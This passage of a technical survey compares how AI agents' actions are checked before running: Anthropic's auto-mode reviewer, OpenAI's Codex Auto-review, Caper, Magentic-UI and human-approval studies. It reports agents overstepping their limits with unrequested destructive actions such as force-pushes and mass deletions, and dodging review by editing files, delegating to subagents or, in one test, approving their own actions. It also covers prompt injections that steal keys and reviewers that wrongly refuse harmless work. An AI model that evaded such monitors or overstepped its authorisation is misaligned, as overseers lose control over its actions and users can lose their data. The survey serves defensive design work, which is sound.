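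1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own narrow permissions, such as one for a code formatter. Auto mode suspends permissions that would allow arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
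3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it reads the transcript and produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the first stage flags an action, the same model rereads the transcript and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

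Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overeagerness, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It collected the overeagerness cases from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| | Harmless real calls refused | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
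| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn refusals, so it reduces wrongful refusals and adds misses. The trade is easy to understand from a long session. Suppose 200 harmless actions reach the reviewer. With the first stage alone, it would refuse 17 of them on average. At 0.4%, it would refuse 0.8 on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

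1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. In practice the errors are likely to cluster. An agent that keeps uploading files to a company server the reviewer doesn't recognise will collect several refusals in one session, while other sessions have none. The share of sessions with a wrongful refusal would then be lower than 55%, but the unlucky ones would be more annoying.

The 17% figure is less certain than the 0.4% figure. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

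In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had authorised the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Treating "get rid of the obvious ones" as permission for 212 deletions would be the same mistake. The engineers tried to correct it by rewording the reviewer's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

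Anthropic's configuration guide sets out four levels in the reviewer's instructions: hard denials, soft denials, exceptions and explicit user requests. Hard denials apply whatever the user wants. Soft denials block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user explicitly requests the exact action. "Clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. By the same standard, "tidy up our customer contacts" would not authorise any deletions, while "delete these 14 contacts" would.

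A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer should then block matching actions until the user lifts the limit. The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the transcript at every check, so Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw disappeared this way. For a firm ban, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code applies before the reviewer runs.

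The second tier also has a weakness, because editing a file can have the same effect as running a command. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old build artifacts. When the usual command for deleting artifacts was missing, the agent often edited the files that recorded them. Of its 253 state-changing actions, 36.8% were edits of this kind that never reached the reviewer. If the contacts agent kept its customer list in a project file, it could likewise delete all 212 rows in a routine edit, without review. In the study, auto mode missed 81% of the out-of-scope actions overall, and 70% of those the reviewer did examine. These rates don't contradict the 17%, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

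Anthropic calls auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each request carefully. The second group may be small. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer planted dangerous commands than the reviewer model did.

### Auto-review: a reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

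Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit those in a permitted folder, and run local commands without network access. In manual mode, it has to ask the user before doing anything beyond that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second Codex agent, instead of the user, answers these requests.

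The sandbox determines which actions need review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer handles commands that ask for wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools whose settings require approval. It considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely impact. It may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

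Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. With the reviewer, only 3 did.

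The approval rate here, 713 out of 720 (99.0%), is close to the 99.1% that Trębacz and colleagues measured on a sample of requests that users had approved. Neither figure measures how well the reviewer detects dangerous actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Trębacz and colleagues tested detection on synthetic cases. Their reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The denial rate for injection attacks fell to 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the extra misses not serious.

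Auto-review's 90.3% and the 83% for auto mode (which missed 17%) don't show that Auto-review is better, because the two were tested on different kinds of cases. OpenAI generated the cases for Auto-review, while auto mode was tested on 52 actions that Claude really attempted, and a generated case may well be more obvious than a real one.

The bigger difference is that auto-review does not check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Skipping them saves time and money, and the sandbox limits the damage, but the agent can still delete every file in the folder it is allowed to edit. A hosted CRM tool runs outside the sandbox, so the reviewer would check a deletion there only if the tool's description or the company's settings marked the call as needing approval.

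OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues were fixing these cases but don't expect a reviewer model ever to give firm guarantees. They also caution that a reviewer offers little protection from a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### What the reviewer should see

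The three reviewers read quite different material.

| | JevAct | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's own messages | Yes | No | Those shown to the user |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes, except read-only lookups | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Tool results | Yes | No | Yes, shortened |
| Other material | The policy, with dates and rankings worked out by code | The project's standing instructions and a few facts gathered by code | Whatever it finds through its own read-only checks |

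Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into approving an action. An agent that has decided to delete something may write that the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a reviewer that reads this may believe it. Anthropic also hides tool results, because an attacker's text enters through them. If a file contains instructions to send the agent's passwords to a website, the reviewer doesn't need to read the file, because sending passwords to a strange website is wrong whatever led the agent to do it.

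Because the agent itself still reads the file, a separate program first scans tool results and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection. The warning is meant to steer the agent's behavior, while the reviewer still approves or blocks its actions.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. The reviewer did worse on the overeagerness cases when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but refused actions that users had plainly asked for.

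Hiding the results has a drawback, which Anthropic accepts. If the agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. *ToolFence* (2026) offers a compromise in which the reviewer receives a label for each value in the call, showing whether it came from the user, a particular tool or the model. The reviewer can then identify the source of abc123 without reading any text that an attacker might have written.

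Similarly, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode now runs a repository status check before a command that could discard unsaved work, and gives the reviewer the result. This provides the reviewer with a fact it needs from a source the agent didn't choose.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much such information helps. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks as Ji and colleagues. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), 78 of 84 (93%) and 28 of 35 (80%).

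The reviewers had little chance of doing better, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but the benchmark's answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, a restriction that isn't in the request. A careful person in the reviewer's place would also have missed many of the out-of-scope actions, or would have asked.

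Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence that stated whose objects the agent could change and where. They resubmitted the actions to nine models, which all followed the same reviewing procedure.

| What the reviewer had | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, with tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, with the current owner and status of each object | 59% | 1% |

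Tool results helped only when the reviewer was also told what was off limits. A result showing that a file belongs to a colleague is no use to a reviewer that hasn't been told colleagues' files are out of scope. Once the scope was stated, the results helped most when a command contained only an identifier. Reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the results and 4% with them.

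This weakens the case for hiding all tool results, at least for agents that refer to records by number. A reviewer can't judge a call to delete contact 48213 if it can't look up the contact. But Yang and colleagues didn't put any hostile text in what their reviewers read, so they didn't test the danger that worries Anthropic. Trusted code could fetch facts for the reviewer, such as a contact's owner and last activity, which would give most of the benefit with less of the risk. Some risk would remain, because an owner's name or a notes field can contain whatever a stranger typed into a web form.

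In these tests, stating the scope in the request worked better than using a more capable reviewer. With a more capable model, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real manager's instructions often aren't. Still, the sales manager could type "only contacts that I own, and archive rather than delete" in ten seconds, and this might help more than a better reviewer.

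Codex's reviewer failed in another way, by approving some actions that it had rated as having little authorisation. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as having little authorisation. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. A company that wants all unauthorised actions blocked has to write that into the reviewer's policy.

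Sometimes neither the conversation nor the earlier results show what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever cleaning instructions a project contains. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's environment with the network off, records what changed, and gives the reviewer a short report. Caper keeps the new state if the reviewer allows the command and restores the old one otherwise.

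To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file it should leave alone. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
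| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence, the reviewer could not distinguish harmful cases from their harmless twins, and it blocked most of the twins. Predicted effects did not make it less likely to block them, but observed effects let it tell the two apart. When Auto mode judged the same tasks from the transcript, 62.7% ended in harm. Replacing its reviewer with Caper reduced this to 6.9%.

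The tasks suit Caper because the harm in them is always a change to a local file. On a broader set of coding tasks, replacing auto mode's reviewer reduced harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox. To use it on a hosted CRM, the company would need a test copy of the database where the deletion could run first.

### What happens after a refusal

All three systems explain the refusal and let the agent try something else, because an agent that stopped at every refusal would be of little use for long tasks. They differ in how long they let the agent keep trying.

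| | What the agent receives | Limit on refusals | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevAct | The violations and failed questions, for its next attempt only | 2 for a state-changing call, 1 for a hand-off | The next proposal goes ahead unchecked |
| Auto mode | The reason, and an instruction not to work around the block | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The user approves actions by hand |
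| Auto-review | The reason, and an instruction to find a safer way or ask | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Codex ends the turn |

Feedback from the reviewing model often helps an agent recover from a denied action. Trębacz and colleagues report that at OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it received. Feedback also makes wrongful refusals less disruptive, because the agent usually loses one attempt instead of the whole task.

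But each retry gives a bad action another chance to get through. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of action 17% of the time, and an agent keeps proposing variations of it. If the reviewer judged each one independently, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, in three attempts and about 98% in twenty. Similar proposals tend to get similar verdicts, so the real figures should be lower, but the risk still justifies a limit. The second number in each product's limit covers agents that mix refused actions with harmless ones, since any approval resets the count of consecutive refusals.

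JevAct's limit, by contrast, lets the agent proceed. After two refusals of a state-changing call, the feedback tells the agent to talk to the customer instead of calling the tool again. The agent's next proposal then goes ahead without a check, even if it is the same call. The check, which JevAct calls a write gate, can therefore delay an action but not prevent it, so it is closer to a steering policy than a gate.

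This may be a reasonable choice for customer service, because a mistaken reviewer can't trap a customer in an endless loop and an honest agent usually changes its proposal when the reviewer objects. It would be a bad choice for the 212 deletions. A company could keep JevAct's questions but send the third proposal to a person. The code checks could also refuse outright when the records prove a violation, since proposing the action again doesn't make it acceptable.

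Falling back to a person works only if one is available. When auto mode launched, a run without a user ended once it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An overnight job can now finish the rest of its work after a few wrongful refusals, but an agent that has gone wrong can also continue.

The user can overrule the reviewer. In Codex, the user picks a denied action from a list and approves it for one retry. OpenAI still sends the retry through the reviewer, along with the approval, and the reviewer may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In auto mode, the user can restate the request, but the message has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as a force-push and the branch it targets.

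A reviewer may also return no verdict because of a timeout or a fault, in which case Claude Code refuses the action. Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Yang and colleagues accidentally measured the effect of refusing by default when they replaced Claude Code's reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5. The new model declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code counted each one as a block. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, while wrongful refusals rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorised actions.

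### When the agent delegates

A general-purpose agent may pass part of its task to a subagent, which is another run of a model with its own instructions and history. This can defeat a reviewer that relies on the user's messages. Suppose the contacts agent decides on its own to delete inactive customers and tells a subagent, "Delete these 212 contacts." In the subagent's history, that instruction takes the place of the user's request, so a reviewer that reads only this history will find an explicit order for the deletion.

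Auto mode therefore checks the work at three points, including before the subagent starts and each time it acts. Before the subagent starts, the reviewer compares its instructions with the user's request, while the original conversation is still available, and can stop the delegation. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the same tiers as the main agent's, and the subagent's own settings can't switch it to a more permissive mode.

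The last check comes when the subagent finishes. A subagent with harmless instructions may have read a hostile web page partway through its task, so the reviewer checks everything the subagent did, along with its final report. Anthropic chose to keep the results even if something looks wrong, so the main agent still receives the report, but with a security warning at the top.

The final check is thus a steering policy. If the subagent has already deleted the contacts, the warning can't restore them and can only keep the main agent from trusting the subagent's report and acting on it. Only the check before delegation could prevent the deletion of the 212 customers' contacts, and it depends on judging whether a vague request covers a specific, destructive act, the kind of judgement the reviewer most often got wrong.

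Agents working side by side can also influence each other through messages. According to Anthropic's documentation, since version 2.1.222 of Claude Code, the reviewer examines each message from Claude to another agent before it is delivered. Without this check, one agent could ask another to do something that the reviewer had just refused, and the second agent's history would not show the refusal.

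## Asking a person to approve plans and actions

Auto mode asks the user after repeated refusals, and CUGA's Tool Approval asks whenever a listed tool appears in the agent's code. Designers of such checks have to decide what to ask about, when to ask, what information to show, and which answers to offer. On the contacts task, the company could have the sales manager approve the plan once, every merge, or only the deletion of 212 customers. The request could show a line of code or a list of names. The manager could be given buttons only to approve or reject, or also one to archive the customers instead.

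An approval check is a gate, because the agent can't continue until a person answers. But it stops only what the person refuses, so its effectiveness depends on how well people judge the requests they receive.

### Magentic-UI: an editable plan and a guard on actions

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that involves the user throughout a task. The agent browses the web, writes code and handles files, and a model called the Orchestrator directs the work.

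1. The user types a request. If it is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question.
2. The Orchestrator writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit, add, delete or reorder steps, or describe the changes in a message. The agent does nothing until the user accepts the plan.
3. During execution, the Orchestrator keeps assessing progress. If the plan no longer fits, it writes a new one, and the user has to accept that too.
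4. Before each action, a component called the action guard determines whether to ask the user.
5. The user can pause the agent or take over its browser at any time, and can go through the record of its actions at the end.

Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for plans so that users could read and edit them. A Python program like CaMeL's would be more exact, but few sales managers could correct one. The drawback is that an accepted plan doesn't strictly limit what the agent does. Mozannar and colleagues often found it doing more in a step than the description mentioned.

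The action guard covers some of that gap. The developer puts each kind of action into one of three classes.

| Class | Example | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a model decide whether to ask |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Lets the action run |

The middle class is necessary because a click might open a menu or pay for a flight. The deciding model reads the proposed action and the history, then judges whether the effects would be hard to undo or would affect privacy, security or other people. It is instructed to request approval when unsure. In the CRM, a search would never need approval and a deletion always would. An edit could fall in the middle, since correcting a typo is harmless but overwriting a phone number may not be. If the model wrongly judges an edit to be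 harmless, the manager won't be asked to approve it.

Magentic-UI also lets the user list the websites that the agent may visit. Before visiting any other site, the agent must ask the user for permission, giving the address and its reason.

### What the user contributed

To measure how much a user's help improves the agent's accuracy, Mozannar and colleagues had another model play the user on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take research and tools to answer. Running on GPT-4o, the agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, usually once.

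That understates how much the simulated user helped. It also gave feedback on the plans, and in 18% of tasks it supplied the final answer itself because the agent had none. If all those answers were correct, they could account for most of the gain. The human-written plans often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the simulated user's instructions to stop it from giving the answer away, but it still did so in about 6% of the tasks where the agent gave a final answer.

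The score rose to only 42.6% with a second simulated user, which had a stronger model but no plan. Knowledge of the task therefore seems to have helped more than general ability. This is encouraging for the contacts task, where the manager knows which customers matter and the agent doesn't. However, GAIA measures correct answers, and a user who can help with a question may still approve a harmful action.

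To test safety, Mozannar and colleagues wrote 24 adversarial scenarios with risky requests, phishing pages and prompt injections. None succeeded with the default settings. With the safeguards switched off, the phishing pages still failed, but some injections worked, and the agent gave away private keys. In one case, it logged into its own web interface to approve its own actions, so an approval screen has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

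The comparison shows that the safeguards matter as a group, but it doesn't measure the effect of approvals alone. Many scenarios counted as successes because the agent stopped and waited for approval, but a real user would then have had to give the right answer. The sandbox provided a second defence. When the agent got permission to read a private key, the attempt failed because the key wasn't in the sandbox.

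Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Participants liked editing the plan, mostly to add their own preferences. Half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to be asked about payments. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no. Three found it excessive to have to approve plan changes they had requested themselves.

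One participant noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study's twelve participants are too few to show how common this is, but an earlier, larger study found a similar attitude towards plans.

### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people completed six simulated everyday tasks with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model. It first wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. Depending on which of four groups they were in, participants could change the plan, the actions, both or neither. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the correct result.

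| Task | Original plan | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
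| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving participants fixed some mistakes. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always left one out. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few got the task right. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who supervised the actions corrected this in some runs and raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%.

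Editing could also damage a good plan. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when participants could change only the plan. Statistical tests supported the effects on the currency, alarm and Japan tasks, but the other differences in the table may be due to chance.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. The currency plan never worked as written, yet 80% to 89% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it. Trust in the credit card plan was about as high, which looks more reasonable because that plan succeeded 78% of the time despite its flaw. Being able to edit plans didn't help participants tell good plans from bad ones, and it increased their mental effort and lowered their confidence. One participant wrote that planning was challenging and that they mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

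A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but people might still miss the ones that remain, since a rare mistake in a well-written plan may be harder to spot. As more plans are good to begin with, the damage from needless edits matters more.

The study also shows why approving a plan can't replace a check on the tool call. Of 717 runs with a high-quality plan, 235 (33%) still ended in the wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent entered a wrong value in a call. For example, the manager could approve "archive customers with no orders for two years", and the agent could then enter two months in the call.

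### How often to ask

If the agent asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a task has 30 steps and each has a 2% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

or 45%, and the user may have to start again. A check after every ten steps would limit the loss to ten steps, but each check takes the user's time.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time. It is based on how people in a preliminary study dealt with errors, which was to confirm the results, look for the mistake, correct it, and have the agent redo the work. In a test with 48 people, checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Checking every step was unpopular, and one person in the preliminary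 study would rather have done the task without the agent.

This schedule suits mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the work. It would be wrong for the 212 deletions, because the customers might already be deleted by the time of a check ten steps later. Irreversible calls need their own check beforehand, as in Magentic-UI, whatever the schedule for the rest of the task.

### What a 97% approval rate means

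Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it says most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That concession weakens the inference a good deal. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. Because these rates are so close, measuring whether users catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

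The 39% is also less reassuring than it looks, because users have preferences about plans and may reject one only because they want something done differently. Participants in the Magentic-UI study edited plans largely for this reason. The figure does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them, but given He and colleagues' results, they may still overlook a flaw.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue, because people had to choose them. By Anthropic's count in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for whole programming languages, such as one for every Python command, which allow nearly as much. If these percentages are of all active users, almost everyone with a rule has a very broad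 one. In addition, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

Many users no longer have an approval gate for most commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically. Without automatic approval, such users could face hundreds of prompts in a session.

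Users who turn prompts off may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well when the agent is heading in the wrong direction, but it is much less useful for a single command that deletes a database in a second.

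In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their habits and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
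| They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| They look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Still, the answers suggest that attention isn't uniformly low, since most respondents say they reserve it for requests that could do damage. That is a sensible way to handle a stream of mostly harmless requests, but it only works if people recognise the dangerous ones.

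### The test with 1,053 testers

To try to answer that question, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran regardless of what the tester clicked. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

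| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding such a tester as a second check behind auto mode would have caught only six more commands, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

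The 13.6% may not apply to ordinary users, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' interviews, some practitioners paid less attention in controlled environments and relied on the sandbox to protect them. The testers may have done the same, since nothing in the test environment could do real harm.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it also sells the automated alternative, and longer unattended sessions mean more use of its models. It chose the commands, the setting and the comparison, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. "Clearly dangerous" commands are an easy test for a reviewer model. Auto mode missed a larger share of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, and most of the out-of-scope actions in Ji and colleagues' tasks. The announcement also includes no rate of wrongful refusals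 from the experiment.

Fatigue may not explain the entire fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. The decline shows how repetition affects attention only if each tester got the dangerous prompt at a random point, and Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose when to show it.

Code review, a related task, provides independent evidence of the same tendency. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same period, so a general relaxation of standards doesn't explain the change. Growing justified trust could explain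 part of it, but Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit under a rising workload fits the data better.

Even with these caveats, more than six in seven professionals failed to stop a plainly dangerous command under the experiment's conditions, which the approval rate can't show. Owners of a real project would have to catch commands of this kind several times as often to match the reviewer model. Some surely would, but a company can't assume that everyone who uses its agent would.

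Anthropic's second comparison, from real use, is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model classified the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

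### Plain descriptions and standing rules

People did considerably better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Every approval request described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

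Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Design | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
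| Model passes some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The gap between 59.6% in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment has several possible causes. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and they answered 18 requests instead of dozens. More than a third of those requests were overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert. The stakes were also lower, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

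The consequences of an action influenced participants' answers. When they had to approve or reject each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but harmless, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, even though the action was plainly described.

The second design's results should worry anyone who plans to have a model flag doubtful actions for a person to review. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. Refusing every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three actions that the user's tasks needed.

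Writing rules in advance helped least, mainly because participants postponed their decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants had approved 133. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", though they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. This design fell about 20 percentage points short of approving every action, a statistically reliable difference. Its shortfall against the second design wasn't reliable after correction for multiple tests.

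A gate that asks for approval can still let an action through, because the person may say yes. A company that has already decided against an action should therefore write a gate that refuses it.

### What to show, and which answers to offer

Many prompts show a command but not its effect, which is what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports with this problem. For example, "python3 setup.py" reveals little about its effects, as does "make clean", an example from Wu and colleagues. Salerno and colleagues found that 32% of respondents check which file a request names and 25% focus on the command or title, so prompts should put the most important fact where people look.

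For the contacts task, a poor request would be "Allow delete_contacts(ids)?" A better one would read, "Permanently delete 212 customers, 9 of whom ordered this year." The company's own software should work out those numbers from the database, because if the agent has misunderstood the task or been misled by an injection, its description of the action would be wrong in the same way.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing the person whether and how an action can be undone. This could affect their decision more than the type of action does. For example, deleting a contact that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days is less serious than overwriting one with no backup.

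Users often want to tell the agent more than a yes-or-no question allows. The four participants who wanted a third option in Magentic-UI might have used it to change the plan. In the CRM, replying "archive them instead" would let the agent finish the job without deleting any records, and "only these 14" would limit the deletion to those records.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limit. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. The manager might need one button for "don't delete these customers" and another for "don't remove any customers during this task". The second answer should become a rule that a gate applies to later calls,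 since an agent might otherwise clear the fields of a record it wasn't allowed to delete.

The answer "don't ask again" needs the most care. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests offering a narrow rule that the user has to confirm. For example, after a user approves several emails to the same colleague, the system could propose allowing messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. This would remove many prompts without creating a rule as broad as one that allows every Python command.

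Yan also proposes a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and an undo option afterwards. This treats silence as approval, which is reasonable for archiving a contact but not for sending an email, which the user can't undo.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in the commercial agents' usability, transparency and user control.

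### Approvals worth asking for

A request is most useful when the answer depends on something only the person knows. The manager knows whether "tidy up" includes removing customers and which dormant accounts the company hopes to win back. Asking about this at the start takes little time and gives later checks a stated scope, which helped the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' tests. The manager is less suited to finding technical flaws in the plan, so a verifier or a second model should look for those.

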